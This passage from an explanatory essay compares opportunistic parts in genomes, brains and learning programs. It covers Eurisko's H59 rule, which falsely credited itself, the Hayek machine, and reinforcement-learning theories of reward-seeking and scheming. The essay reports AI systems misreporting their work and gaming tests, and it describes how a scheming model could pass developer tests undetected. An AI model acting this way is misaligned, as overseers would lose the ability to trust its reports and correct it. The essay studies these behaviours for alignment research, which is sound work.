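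The best evidence for Haig's theory concerns growth. In mice, the father's copy of a gene called *Igf2* makes a fetus grow, while the mother's copy of *Igf2r* breaks down the growth factor that *Igf2* produces. This fits the theory because a larger fetus takes more from the mother, whose future offspring may have a different father. The two effects largely cancel out. If the mother's copy of *Igf2* is also active, the fetus grows larger than normal.

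Haig suggested that such conflicts might help explain why people struggle to make decisions and stick to them. The biologist Robert Trivers went further, saying that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". Okasha calls the idea interesting but speculative.

The philosopher David Spurrett argues in *Does Intragenomic Conflict Predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* that conflict within a person doesn't follow from conflict between genes over how to build the brain. Suppose selection on genes from the father favours more crying in infants, because crying gets more milk, and selection on genes from the mother favours less. The baby ends up with a single tendency to cry. That tendency may not be the one that would best serve its genes as a whole, but the baby has no separate maternal and paternal parts of its mind competing over each cry.

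Spurrett thinks a weaker version is plausible, in which imprinted genes change the balance between existing brain systems. Researchers have made mouse embryos in which some cells had DNA only from fathers or only from mothers. The father-only cells were more common in the hypothalamus, which helps control appetite and other drives, and the mother-only cells were more common in the cortex. Haig speculated that this division might correspond roughly to passion and reason, but wrote that too little was known for anything except wild speculation.

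Even if he were right, the hypothalamus itself would not be opportunistic. It might have more influence than is good for the whole, but the genes that enlarged it would be the ones to spread. This is why Spurrett calls such brain systems proxies for the genes' interests.

### Selfish neurons

Dennett came to think that he had stopped dividing the mind at least one step too early in his homuncular functionalism. Neurons are living cells that need energy and raw materials. On his revised view, individual neurons compete for these and for influence in their networks. He took the phrase "selfish neurons" from the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung.

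Dennett developed the idea in a 2013 talk, which *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc* quotes. When the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich sewed a monkey's fingers together, the brain areas that represented the individual fingers shrank, and other functions could use the space. After he removed the stitches, the areas soon returned to nearly their earlier size. Dennett asked what the neurons got out of changing jobs. He answered that an idle neuron stops receiving certain chemical signals and may eventually die, so it takes whatever work it can get.

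He also wondered whether a genetic switch had made neurons partly "feral", with some of the independence of their single-celled ancestors. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities notes that he presented this only as the wildest of speculations. The blog rejects the idea, and doubts that a struggle among neurons could produce well-formed sentences or a coherent personality.

Another objection is that all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg, so they are nearly identical genetically. A gene that made neurons take more energy than their work justified would also be present in the cells that produce sperm and eggs, and the usual half of the sperm or eggs would inherit it. It could spread only if people with such neurons had more children. By this reasoning, neurons have as little to compete over as sterile worker ants.

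Cancer shows that cells can compete even when they are nearly identical. Cells make mistakes when they copy their DNA, and a mutation may let one cell divide faster than its neighbours. Its descendants can then take over an organ, even though they will die with the body if they kill it. Selection within one lifetime has favoured them at the body's expense. Bodies have safeguards against this, including programmed cell death, in which a damaged cell destroys itself.

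But mature neurons rarely divide. A neuron with a mutation that helped it get more energy would have no descendants to inherit the mutation, so selection could not build on it. Dennett accepted part of this contrast, describing neurons as good team players that compete to stay active, unlike cancer cells, which multiply.

Selection can still act by killing some neurons and sparing others, and developing brains do this on a large scale. *Neural cell competition sculpting brain from cradle to grave*, a 2025 review, estimates that 25–35% of the main excitatory neurons and up to 40% of the inhibitory neurons in a rodent's cortex die. *Origin, Development, and Synaptogenesis of Cortical Interneurons* gives a similar figure for inhibitory neurons, but only about 12% for excitatory ones.

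The usual explanation is that neurons compete for growth factors released by the tissues they connect to. If 100 neurons reach a tissue that releases enough for only 60, the other 40 die, leaving about as many neurons as the tissue can use. *A cell fitness selection model for neuronal survival during development* calls this the prevailing model, but adds that biologists still have a poor understanding of which cells survive.

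The competition seems to serve the whole brain. *Modulation of Apoptosis Controls Inhibitory Interneuron Number in the Cortex* found that the death of inhibitory neurons adjusts their number to stabilise the brain's activity. Inhibitory neurons that receive strong inputs from excitatory ones are more likely to survive, which suggests the brain keeps the cells it is using.

The evidence for competition among young neurons is therefore strong, but the evidence that neurons benefit by harming the brain is very weak. Merzenich's monkey experiments don't show this, because idle brain tissue taking on other work is useful. A commenter on Dennett's talk made this point, and another compared the process to load balancing in a computer. Better evidence would be a kind of neuron that attracted growth factors without doing useful work and survived more often as a result, while the brain performed worse.

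### Guile without a plan

The four questions from Williamson's definition give different answers for these cases. An independent interest counts as a different objective.

| Case | Different objective? | Unchecked discretion? | Gain at the whole's expense? | Misrepresentation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* haplotype | Yes | Largely | Yes | No, it disables its rivals |
| Father's copy of *Igf2* | Yes | No, *Igf2r* counteracts it | Only if *Igf2r* fails | No |
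| Cancer cell | Yes | Yes, if it escapes the body's safeguards | Yes, until the body dies | Sometimes |
| Competing neuron | Not shown | Partly | Not shown | Not shown |

The *t* haplotype breaks the rule of fair inheritance by poisoning rival sperm, which doesn't involve a false report. A gene that made a baby cry harder than its hunger justified would come closer to lying, but it would mislead the mother rather than the rest of the baby.

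Some tumours seem to mislead the body they belong to. They display large amounts of PD-L1, a protein that healthy cells use to restrain attacks by the immune system. If the protein normally signals healthy tissue, the tumour survives by sending a false signal. No cell planned this, but cells that happened to display more of the protein were more likely to escape attack. Something similar can happen in learning programs. A rule in Eurisko, an early AI program, gained credit by adding its name to other rules' discoveries.

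A tumour can't be opportunistic if "calculated" is read strictly. But Williamson cared about guile because it makes reports unreliable, and an immune cell that relies on PD-L1 makes the same error whether or not anyone meant to mislead it. Intention matters more after someone adds a safeguard. A buyer who hears that an auditor is coming can change his invoices the same afternoon, whereas when a new suppressor appears, a driving gene keeps making the same poison until a mutation happens to get around the suppressor.

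## What parts do when each is paid separately: Eurisko, classifier systems and the Hayek machine

Ordinary training adjusts every part of a neural network to reduce one shared loss. Some older learning programs instead tracked each part's credit separately and gave more influence to the parts with the most credit. Their designers had to decide which parts to strengthen or weaken after a result, a problem called credit assignment. If they got this wrong, a part could build up credit without helping the program.

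### How a rule in Eurisko got to the top

Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) described a program that invented its own rules of thumb and used them to look for discoveries. It worked on mathematics, chip design and a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Eurisko's fleets won the game's national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win, because he reviewed the program's work every morning and deleted bad rules.

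Eurisko gave each rule a score from 0 to 1,000 called Worth, which Lenat intended as a measure of how useful the rule had been. Other things being equal, the program preferred rules with higher Worth when several suited a task. It also recorded which rules deserved credit for what. In *Starting EURISKO* (1981), Lenat's log of one run, a rule called H7 proposes looking for examples of perfect squares, and the program labels the task "CreditTo H7" before finding 200 of them. The log also shows the code of a rule that looked for rules that had created "garbage" and deleted those with a Worth of 175 or less.

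One of the first rules Eurisko invented, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but he couldn't see what it was doing so well. He watched it closely and found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This comes close to opportunism as Williamson defined it. The false entries raised H59's Worth whether or not the program learned anything, so the rule had an interest separate from the program's. It also had discretion, because every rule had full access to Eurisko's code and nothing checked what H59 wrote. Its gain harmed the program, presumably by taking up running time that a useful rule could have had. Finally, it misrepresented what it had done in the record the program used to identify which rules had contributed.

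H59 fails only the strict reading of "calculated", because it had no model of anyone to deceive. It took the same step for every valuable conjecture, and Lenat caught it because it carried on while he was watching, when a buyer who takes kickbacks would have stopped.

Even so, Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent, because any safeguard he wrote would be code, which the rules could change. Like a driving gene, H59 couldn't adapt, but the process that produced it could have produced another rule that got around the safeguard. Eurisko could therefore behave as if it contained a resourceful cheat, even though no single rule was resourceful.

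The program was good at finding loopholes in general. In the war game, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat was happy with that loophole because it helped win the tournament. But nothing in the search distinguished a loophole in the game from one in the program's own bookkeeping.

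Another rule classed all machine-made rules as terrible and instructed the program to delete them. It was one of the first rules that Eurisko deleted. It could have done far more damage than H59, but it had nothing to gain, so it was an error rather than opportunism.

Lenat's account of H59 is one paragraph long, and for decades outsiders couldn't check it against the program. White_Flame (2023) reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a search of a public archive turned up the source code in November 2023, and someone has since run it with almost no changes. Researchers can now look for rules like H59 in new runs.

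### A protected judge or a fixed supply of money

Lenat's solution was to put a small amount of code on a protected level that the rules couldn't modify. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) compared H59 to a parasite and doubted that Lenat's solution was a good one. It works only if everything that awards credit is on the protected level, but then the program can't improve its own standards of judgement.

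Miller and Drexler also predicted that rules would get around a ban on crediting themselves. Suppose rule A rates other rules and usually rates rule B highly. B does better when A has more influence, so a version of B that passes some credit back to A will tend to spread. They called this a kickback. The ban doesn't prevent it, because neither rule credits itself. They didn't report seeing it happen.

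They proposed replacing Worth with a currency that rules could pay to each other but couldn't create. Suppose rules A and B each have 500 units and award each other 100 every round. If the units are Worth, both scores rise by 100 a round for as long as the program allows, but if they are currency, the two payments cancel out. If each rule must also pay 10 units a round for computing time, both run out after 50 rounds unless others pay to use them.

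### Holland's bucket brigade

The computer scientist John Holland had already tried paying rules for their work. His classifier systems consist of many simple if-then rules. Each rule responds to something the system senses or to a message from another rule, then acts or posts its own message. Each rule also has a strength that works like a bank balance. Rules bid a fraction of their strength for a turn, and the winners pay their bids to the rules whose messages set up that turn. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing water to a fire.

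Suppose a robot reaches its charger using three rules in order. Rule 1 turns it towards a door, rule 2 takes it through, and rule 3 plugs it in, which earns a reward of 100. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its current strength.

| After run | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| 3 | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |

The reward goes only to rule 3, which can then pass more strength to rule 2, which can later pass more to rule 1. If the runs continue, all three strengths approach 1,000, where each rule gives 100 and receives 100. The strengths rise without any part of the system having to determine that turning towards the door was useful.

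Trouble starts when several rules are active at once. Suppose a fourth rule spins the wheels whenever the robot sees the charger. This wastes power and cuts the reward from 100 to 80. The system splits the reward equally between the rules that are active when it arrives, so the wheel-spinning rule gets 40. Rule 3's income falls from 100 to 40, so in time it can pay rule 2 only 40, and rule 2 can pay rule 1 no more than that. The harmful rule gains at the expense of the other three, much as a driving gene spreads by taking a larger share of a total that it reduces.

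In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), Eric Baum and Igor Durdanovic blamed leaks like this for the failure of classifier systems to keep long chains of rules together. They cited a 1989 review that found chains were rarely stable beyond a few rules. The slowness of the bucket brigade may also contribute. In the example above, rule 1 earns nothing extra until the third run, and the first rule in a chain of 100 would wait until the hundredth.

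### The Hayek machine

Baum's alternative was the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It contains hundreds or thousands of small programs, which Baum called agents, each with its own wealth. Only one of them can act at a time, and they compete for the right to do so in a series of auctions:

1. Each agent tries out its action on a copy of the current situation and estimates what the result would be worth.
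2. It bids that amount, or all its wealth if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and takes control.
4. It acts, collects any reward from the world, and receives the winning bid in the next auction.

Suppose one agent buys control for 60 and improves the situation so much that the next agent pays 80, giving the first a profit of 20. Another agent also buys at 60 but loses 10, because it makes things worse and the next buyer pays only 50. The machine removes an agent when its wealth falls below its starting capital. If the harmful agent has 30 above that capital from earlier successes, three such trades use up the 30 and the fourth gets it removed. Successful agents produce mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits.

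Harmful agents can't make up their losses by trading among themselves. If the winners pay *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on up to *b*ₙ, and the world then pays a reward *R*, their profits add up to

(*b*₂ − *b*₁) + (*b*₃ − *b*₂) + … + (*R* − *b*ₙ) = *R* − *b*₁

When the agents' profits are added up, every price except the first cancels out, because what one agent pays another receives. The agents can divide the reward in different ways, but for a given first price they can increase their total profit only by getting more from the world.

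Baum and Durdanovic give the bids from a real case in which four agents together solved a Rush Hour puzzle for a reward of 13. In Rush Hour, the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one of them out. The profits here exclude a small tax on computing and the shares that agents pay to their creators.

| Agent | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
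| A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| A1198 | 13.741 | 13.000 | −0.741 |

The profits add up to 6.251, which is the reward minus the first payment. A1198 bid slightly too much and lost money on this puzzle, but it made a profit on others.

### What it learned to do with blocks

The main test was Blocks World, in which the machine copies a stack of coloured blocks. It can move one block at a time between three other stacks, and it earns a reward only if it outputs "Done" when the copy is perfect. A tall stack may take hundreds of moves, so most of the useful work happens long before any reward.

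In the best run, the machine solved almost 90% of problems with 200 blocks. About a thousand agents had evolved into three types that nobody had programmed. Cleaners removed wrongly placed blocks, stackers added correct ones, and closers output "Done". Their bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so a stacker that made progress could sell for more than it had paid.

In this run, Baum and Durdanovic had helped the machine by giving it a function that counted the correct blocks. Without this function, the agents evolved a rough substitute and solved problems of about 50 blocks. The best competing method, a neural network, solved problems of eight blocks with the function and four without it. Baum and Durdanovic ran these comparisons themselves, and specialists in the other methods might have done better, but the gap is large. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum,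 1999) presented an earlier version that could solve Blocks World problems of any size, but that version also received rewards for partial progress.

Baum and Durdanovic credited the results to two rules. First, everything has an owner, who can't be forced to sell. An owner can keep control by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Second, trades between agents neither create nor destroy money. Baum and Durdanovic tested what happened without each rule.

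When money entered the Hayek machine from outside, for example as a gift to new agents, the agents soon lived off that money and stopped solving problems together. Bugs that created money had the same effect more than once. When a high tax drained money from the system, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents.

They broke the property rule by choosing each winner at random, with higher bidders more likely to win, as some designers of classifier systems had recommended. The machine then never solved a problem of more than six blocks, even with the counting function. Random selection hurts good agents. Suppose an agent pays 60 and creates a situation for which one buyer bids 80 and nine others bid 20. In a normal auction it gets 80. In the random one, the high bidder wins only 31% of the time and the average price is about 38, so the agent will go bankrupt even though it has done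 good work.

This experiment is less conclusive than it looks, because random winners also make more bad moves. If each of 200 moves has a 99% chance of being good, all of them are good in only 13% of attempts, with or without exploitation. The failures caused by free money are better evidence of exploitation, though Baum and Durdanovic describe them only briefly.

### Property in place of supervision

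No agent in the Hayek machine supervises the others. When a stacker does bad work, the next buyer pays it less. Parts with separate interests can therefore cooperate without a hierarchy, at least on puzzles like these. This arrangement resembles the termination payment in Williamson's bracket example.

The machine still needs rules that its agents can't change. An agent that could edit its own balance would do what H59 did. The Hayek machine therefore has a protected level, like Lenat's final version of Eurisko, but that level only has to record who owns what and who has paid, not judge whether a conjecture is interesting or a move is wise.

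Ownership doesn't prevent lying. Suppose an agent buys a situation for 60 and leaves it worth only 50, but makes it look worth 80. It sells at 80 and makes 20, while the buyer loses 30. Miller and Drexler expected gullible buyers to go broke and wary ones to replace them, after which fraud would be much less profitable. In Blocks World, buyers can inspect the blocks. A planner that bought a report from a memory module often couldn't check it, which makes this the more worrying case for a mind. Baum and Durdanovic imagined an economy in which agents sell each other information, but wrote that they hadn't worked out how to make it work.

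The management scholar Thomas Malone thought designers could avoid the problem by building programs that aren't opportunistic. Williamson similarly remarked that robots can simply be obedient. Miller and Drexler's companion paper, *Markets and Computation*, accepts that this may work when one team writes all the parts and they never change. But a system like Eurisko writes new parts, such as H59, and keeps whichever ones earn the most, so those parts can be opportunistic even if the designer meant to prevent it.

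In all these programs, a part could increase its own account without contributing anything. An ordinary neural network has no such accounts, so H59 is weak evidence about what its parts will do. It is much better evidence about systems whose designers score each module separately or let modules score each other.

### Learning by local transactions

In 2020 Michael Chang, Sergey Levine and colleagues applied this approach to modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In their paper on decentralized reinforcement learning through local economic transactions, agents again buy and sell the right to act, but the winner pays the second-highest bid instead of its own.

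This makes it sensible to bid honestly. Suppose an agent can turn the present situation into one worth 80, and its strongest rival bids 60. The agent pays 60 whether it bids 65 or 100. Bidding less than 80 can only risk losing a profitable turn, and bidding more can only risk paying more than the turn is worth. Chang and Levine's group proved that if every agent bids the true value of its action, none can gain by changing its bid alone, and the system as a whole acts optimally. They did not prove that agents will learn to bid this way, or that two agents couldn't gain by changing their bids together.

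The new auction also reopened one of Baum's leaks. If a seller receives credit for the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, each sale creates money. One remedy was to give every agent a duplicate with the same abilities. The two copies bid against each other, which closes most of the gap between the top two bids.

Chai's proposed system of competing modules continues this line of work. Anyone who builds it will have to prevent modules from writing their own names into the performance measurements, as H59 did.

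## When training on one objective gives a part a goal of its own

An ordinary neural network doesn't keep a separate score for each part, but its designers can reintroduce something similar by training some parts on their own losses. Even when all the parts share one loss, that loss may not determine what each part ends up aiming at. In reinforcement learning, a part's behaviour can also affect which parts training strengthens next.

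### Designs that split the objective

In a generative adversarial network, training adjusts the detector to rate fakes as less likely to be real, and adjusts the generator to make fakes that get higher ratings. The two networks have no common loss, so the earlier argument that no part can gain by making the whole do worse doesn't apply.

The generator has a different objective from the detector and succeeds by misleading it. By Wathne and Heide's test, which requires the violation of a norm, this is conflict rather than opportunism. The designers set up the contest, and the detector never relies on the generator to be honest, so misleading it violates no norm, much like bluffing at poker.

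Separate losses are more dangerous when the parts rely on each other. Suppose the designers of the travel program train its memory module on how often the planner accepts its records, not on whether the user gets the right hotel. The module can label each record "certain" or "unsure". The planner accepts 90% of the records labelled "certain" and 50% of those labelled "unsure". Training will teach the module to label every record "certain", including the wrong ones.

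This meets every condition for opportunism except intention. The module has its own objective, the planner can't check the label, and false labels get the module more acceptances at the user's expense. If the planner keeps learning, it will eventually ignore the label. False labels will then no longer mislead it, but the program will also lose a useful signal.

Many large language models split their work in a milder way. They contain specialist modules called experts, and a router sends each word fragment to one or a few of them. Training improves only the experts that handled the fragment. An expert that starts slightly ahead therefore gets more practice, becomes better and attracts still more fragments, while the others stay nearly useless. To prevent this, designers often add a balancing term to the loss:

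*α* × *N* × Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of fragments that go to expert *i*, *P*ᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and *α* is a small number that sets the weight of the balance penalty. With four equally busy experts, *N* × Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ is 1. If one expert has 70% of both the fragments and the probability, and the others have 10% each, the value is 2.08. Training can reduce the penalty by making the router less likely to choose the busy expert.

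The busy expert got its work only by doing it better than its untrained rivals, although the result resembles a department taking over a firm's budget. Each step of training lowered the main loss. The error was that training produced one good expert when the network could have had four. The balancing term then introduces a small conflict, because the router must sometimes pass over the best expert for a fragment. The network can need this term even if no expert is deceptive.

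### A goal that the training examples leave open

Now suppose that all the parts do share one loss. The travel program has to score hotels for quietness, and two of its parts contribute to the score. One measures how quiet a hotel is, *q*, and the other measures its distance from the railway station, *d*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The program adds them up using two adjustable weights, *a* and *b*:

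score = *aq* + *bd*

The score should equal *q*. But in every city in the training data, the noisy hotels happen to be the ones near the station, so *q* and *d* are always equal. The loss for each hotel is then

(*aq* + *bd* − *q*)² = (*a* + *b* − 1)²*q*²

This depends only on the sum of the weights. Its derivative with respect to each weight is 2(*a* + *b* − 1)*q*², so training changes both by equal amounts, keeping the difference between them constant, and stops when they add up to 1. If *a* starts at 0.1 and *b* at 0.5, they finish at 0.3 and 0.7.

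The program now scores every training hotel correctly. Then a user asks about a hotel far from the station but above a nightclub, with a *q* of 0 and a *d* of 1. The program gives it 0.7 and recommends it as fairly quiet.

Engineers often add a mild penalty on large weights, which would gradually pull *a* and *b* together until each was about 0.5, but the nightclub hotel would still score 0.5. A better remedy is to add some similar hotels to the training data. The loss on such a hotel is *b*², so training reduces *b* towards 0.

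So far this is an error in weighting, since the distance part measures distance correctly but the program relies on it too much. The part would have a proxy goal if it also searched, for instance by choosing which hotels the program considers and picking those farthest from the station. It would then conflict with the rest of the program whenever a more distant hotel wasn't quieter. But the training examples give it no reason to lie, because the more distant hotels in them were always quieter and so the conflict never arose.

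AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers the same possibility for a whole AI system. The hotel example shows that this can also happen to a part, and that the outcome may depend on something as arbitrary as the starting weights.

### Reinforcement without regard to reasons

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose a coding model approaches its tasks in one of two ways. It follows pattern A with probability *p* and pattern B with probability 1 − *p*, and these earn average rewards of *R*_A and *R*_B. Its expected reward is

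*J* = *pR*_A + (1 − *p*)*R*_B

Training usually adjusts the log-odds, *z* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because *z* can be any number while *p* has to stay between 0 and 1. A small increase in *z* raises *p* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). If the two rewards stay fixed, the expected reward therefore changes at the rate

d*J*/d*z* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*R*_A − *R*_B)

Training moves *z* in whichever direction raises *J*, so pattern A becomes more common if it yields a higher *J* than B. The formula is the same whether A does this by writing better programs or by making the test software report success too early.

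The factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes rare patterns slow to spread. If A earns 0.2 more than B and the learning rate is 1, the results are:

| Starting probability of A | Gradient at the start | Approximate steps until A reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.018 | 67 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 540 |
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 5,070 |

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls dynamics in which a head start matters "rich-get-richer". If a pattern's initial probability *p* is 0, it never spreads, however much reward it would have earned. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that what a model tries during training therefore limits what reward can select.

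This mechanism does not by itself set one part of a model against the rest. *R*_A and *R*_B are rewards for the whole model, so A can't spread by lowering the model's reward. If A makes the test results misleading, the designers lose. That may well be opportunism by the model against its designers, as when a whole firm cheats its customers and every department shares the profit.

A pattern can also spread without contributing anything. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for how common any trait of a model's answers becomes, and found that it was the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that each answer either has or lacks, it reduces to

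Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*ω*₁ − *ω*₀)

Here *p* is the share of answers with the trait. One step of training multiplies the probability of these answers by *ω*₁ on average, and the probability of the others by *ω*₀. Suppose 20% of a model's answers end with "Hope this helps", and these happen to be the more careful ones. If training multiplies their probability by 1.08 and the probability of the rest by 0.98, the phrase rises to 21.6% of answers, although nobody rewarded the phrase itself.

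Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model rewarded for correct answers to multiple-choice sums. Each sum came with a suggested answer. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests, and the formula tracked the change closely.

They call a trait like this a hitchhiker because suggestions weren't part of the reward. That seems to understate the reward's role a little. Guessing among four options is right only a quarter of the time, so a weak model can earn more reward by following a suggestion that is right half the time. The habit is therefore closer to the distance measure in the hotel example than to "Hope this helps". Either way, the result is an error, because no part of the model gained anything by misleading another.

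### Patterns that bring about their own rewards

In the two-pattern formula, the model's situations are fixed, but behaviour also affects which situations arise. This effect is central to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values. CHAI, the AI research centre where Turner then worked, summarises the idea in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). For example, when someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time this produces a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts, such as the company of friends.

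*Shard Theory*, an overview of the idea, explains with a lollipop how a shard can keep itself going:

1. A small child happens to reach for a bright red lollipop and enjoys it.
2. Learning strengthens the computation behind the reach, which responds to red discs in the middle of the child's view.
3. The computation becomes active whenever a lollipop is visible, and often obtains it, which strengthens the computation further.
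4. If loud crying once brought a lollipop close enough to grab, learning strengthens the crying as well.

Suppose the child used to get two lollipops a week and now gets four by crying. If each lollipop strengthens the habit equally, the habit now grows twice as fast. The child also spends more time near the sweet shop and less in the playground, where she might have learned to love climbing. Learning still strengthens whatever earns more reward in the situations she encounters, but the lollipop shard now affects which situations she encounters.

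This is a good candidate for an independent interest because lollipops make the shard persist even if they ruin the child's teeth, so it can conflict with her other interests. But the shard isn't opportunistic, because any pretence in the crying misleads her parents, not the rest of her mind. A capable model might also consider how its behaviour will affect its own training when choosing what to do, which would make it much more like the robot that waited for training to end.

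Critics object that shard theory explains values by learning, while twin studies suggest that people inherit some of their biases. The usual reply is that genes might affect how a brain learns without specifying what it comes to value. Similarly, people inherit some of their mathematical ability, though the genome is unlikely to contain any mathematics. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Testing is also difficult because each person's shards should depend on a long and mostly unrecorded history of rewards.

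Some critics object that shards have no mathematical definition, so nobody can say how many neurons a shard contains or whether a neuron can move from one shard to another. Others ask how a collection of shards becomes a person who can pursue a single plan for years.

The online discussion *What should we think about shard theory* raises the most relevant objection, that a smarter network may form a concept of reward itself. People sometimes look for fun in general rather than for something specific like lollipops. A mind that always sought reward in this general way would have fewer conflicting local habits, but it might take much more interest in whoever hands out the rewards.

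### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) combine these ideas into one framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They describe an AI in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its behaviour. They predict that a pattern will gain influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected. They also allow for "implicit priors", meaning anything else that makes some patterns more likely than others, such as the habits a language model picks up from human writing.

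To apply it, one draws a diagram of what causes what. Consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model that grades its work. Reward increases the influence of whatever produced it, and patterns with enough influence at the end of training go on to affect what the agent does in use. On this diagram, very different motivations do equally well:

| Motivation | Why it succeeds in training | Likely behaviour in use |
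|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward, or the influence that reward brings | It aims directly at what training selects | It probably keeps following whatever resembles reward |
| Scheming for a long-term goal | It needs influence later, so it earns reward now | It tries to gain power |
| A mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests and flattering the grader | Together, the aims add up to high reward | It depends on the mixture |

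Training reinforces some aims only under certain conditions. For example, an agent might want a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If the easiest way to get a high number is to pass the tests, the aim leads to reward and training reinforces it. But if the agent can edit the file without affecting the reward used in training, the edit does nothing to reinforce the aim. Eurisko's rule H59, by contrast, could benefit from editing a record because the program used that record to decide which rules to favour.

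Developers also test models before releasing them. They might offer an agent a high reward for doing something harmful while they watch. An agent that seeks only reward will accept and reveal its motivation, while a schemer that recognises the test will refuse. Testing can therefore remove reward-seeking but leave scheming, which is more dangerous, unless developers can detect schemers some other way.

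The framework is useful for comparing hypotheses, but it makes few firm predictions. Mallen and Shlegeris note that any behaviour can be described as a collection of motivations, each aimed at the action the AI takes. The predictions therefore have to come from the diagram and the priors, and nobody knows how to weigh the priors against each other. For example, a simplicity prior may favour one general aim, while a speed prior may favour a mixture of quick habits.

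The framework also assumes that the same diagram applies throughout training. If an early penalty stops an agent from ever trying a trick again, the trick won't spread, even if a subtler version would have earned more. A larger omission is what happens when an AI reflects on its own aims. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up, acknowledges this omission and says such reflection might be the main cause of an AI's motivations.

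### Whether varied training favours general aims

*Physics of RL* (2026) describes part of this with a toy mathematical model, in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not. Both approaches improve with use, and progress in one training environment partly carries over to others. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do, it becomes dominant after training on enough different environments. The rarer it is at first, the more environments this takes.

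To see why variety could matter, suppose a model has 100 training sessions, divided equally among some number of environments. A general habit carries over 10% of its practice from each environment to every other, while a local habit carries over only 1%.

| Environments | Practice of a general habit in each | Practice of a local habit in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 19 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 2.0 |

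Both habits get less practice in each environment as the number grows, but the general one loses much less.

*Physics of RL* acknowledges its simplifications. One is the assumption, probably wrong, that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is reasoning about reward. A commenter added that thinking about reward takes effort. If it works only by using the local skills, training is unlikely to favour it over those skills alone. The post proposes finding out which factors matter through experiments on small language models, where researchers can set or measure each factor.

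*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework on several kinds of reinforcement learning, so it is better supported than a toy model.

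It is less certain whether models in general come to seek reward. Apollo and OpenAI found signs of it during one OpenAI training run, but vigji looked for the same effect in the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

### Parts of a model or dispositions of the whole

All these theories describe patterns, traits or motivations competing for influence, so they can sound like theories of rival parts. A cognitive pattern does seem to be a part. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest defining a pattern by how a researcher would remove it, such as by setting some weights to zero, and measuring its influence by how much the AI's behaviour then changes. If a cleaning robot picks up rubbish 90% of the time, but only 30% with some circuit disabled, the circuit has a lot of influence over that choice.

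They write that ascribing a motivation to an AI, by contrast, is only a way of predicting its behaviour and makes no claim about a mechanism inside it. Alex Meinke of Apollo similarly defines reward-seeking, in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), as a model actively reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the answer, and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A well-known game-playing program hacked its reward by driving a boat in circles, without any concept of reward. The definitions of motivation and reward-seeking are both about what the whole model does.

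Others are less strict about the boundary. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* uses "motivations" for features inside a model, between its inputs and its choice of words, which would make them parts. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) recommends talking about patterns because this may match how training works, and judges such language by whether it helps people understand and align models. That standard is reasonable for alignment research, but it doesn't settle whether a pattern has interests that conflict with the model's.

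As with the maze agent, a disposition of the whole model is not evidence that one part is cheating another. If a part were a rival to the rest, disabling it should make the model do better by the measure the rest serves, and the part should have gained its influence by doing whatever caused the harm.

Even then, researchers would have to know that they were following the same part throughout training. Biologists can count copies of a driving gene because cells copy it almost exactly, but a network can change how it represents something from one training step to the next. The full Price equation has an extra term for such changes, which is zero for a trait of the model's answers but may not be zero for a trait of its internal activity. When Soubki and colleagues tracked internal traits, they avoided the problem by training only the layers after the one they were measuring. In ordinary training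 every layer can change, so a circuit that seems to be gaining influence may also be turning into a different one.

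## What has been found inside trained networks

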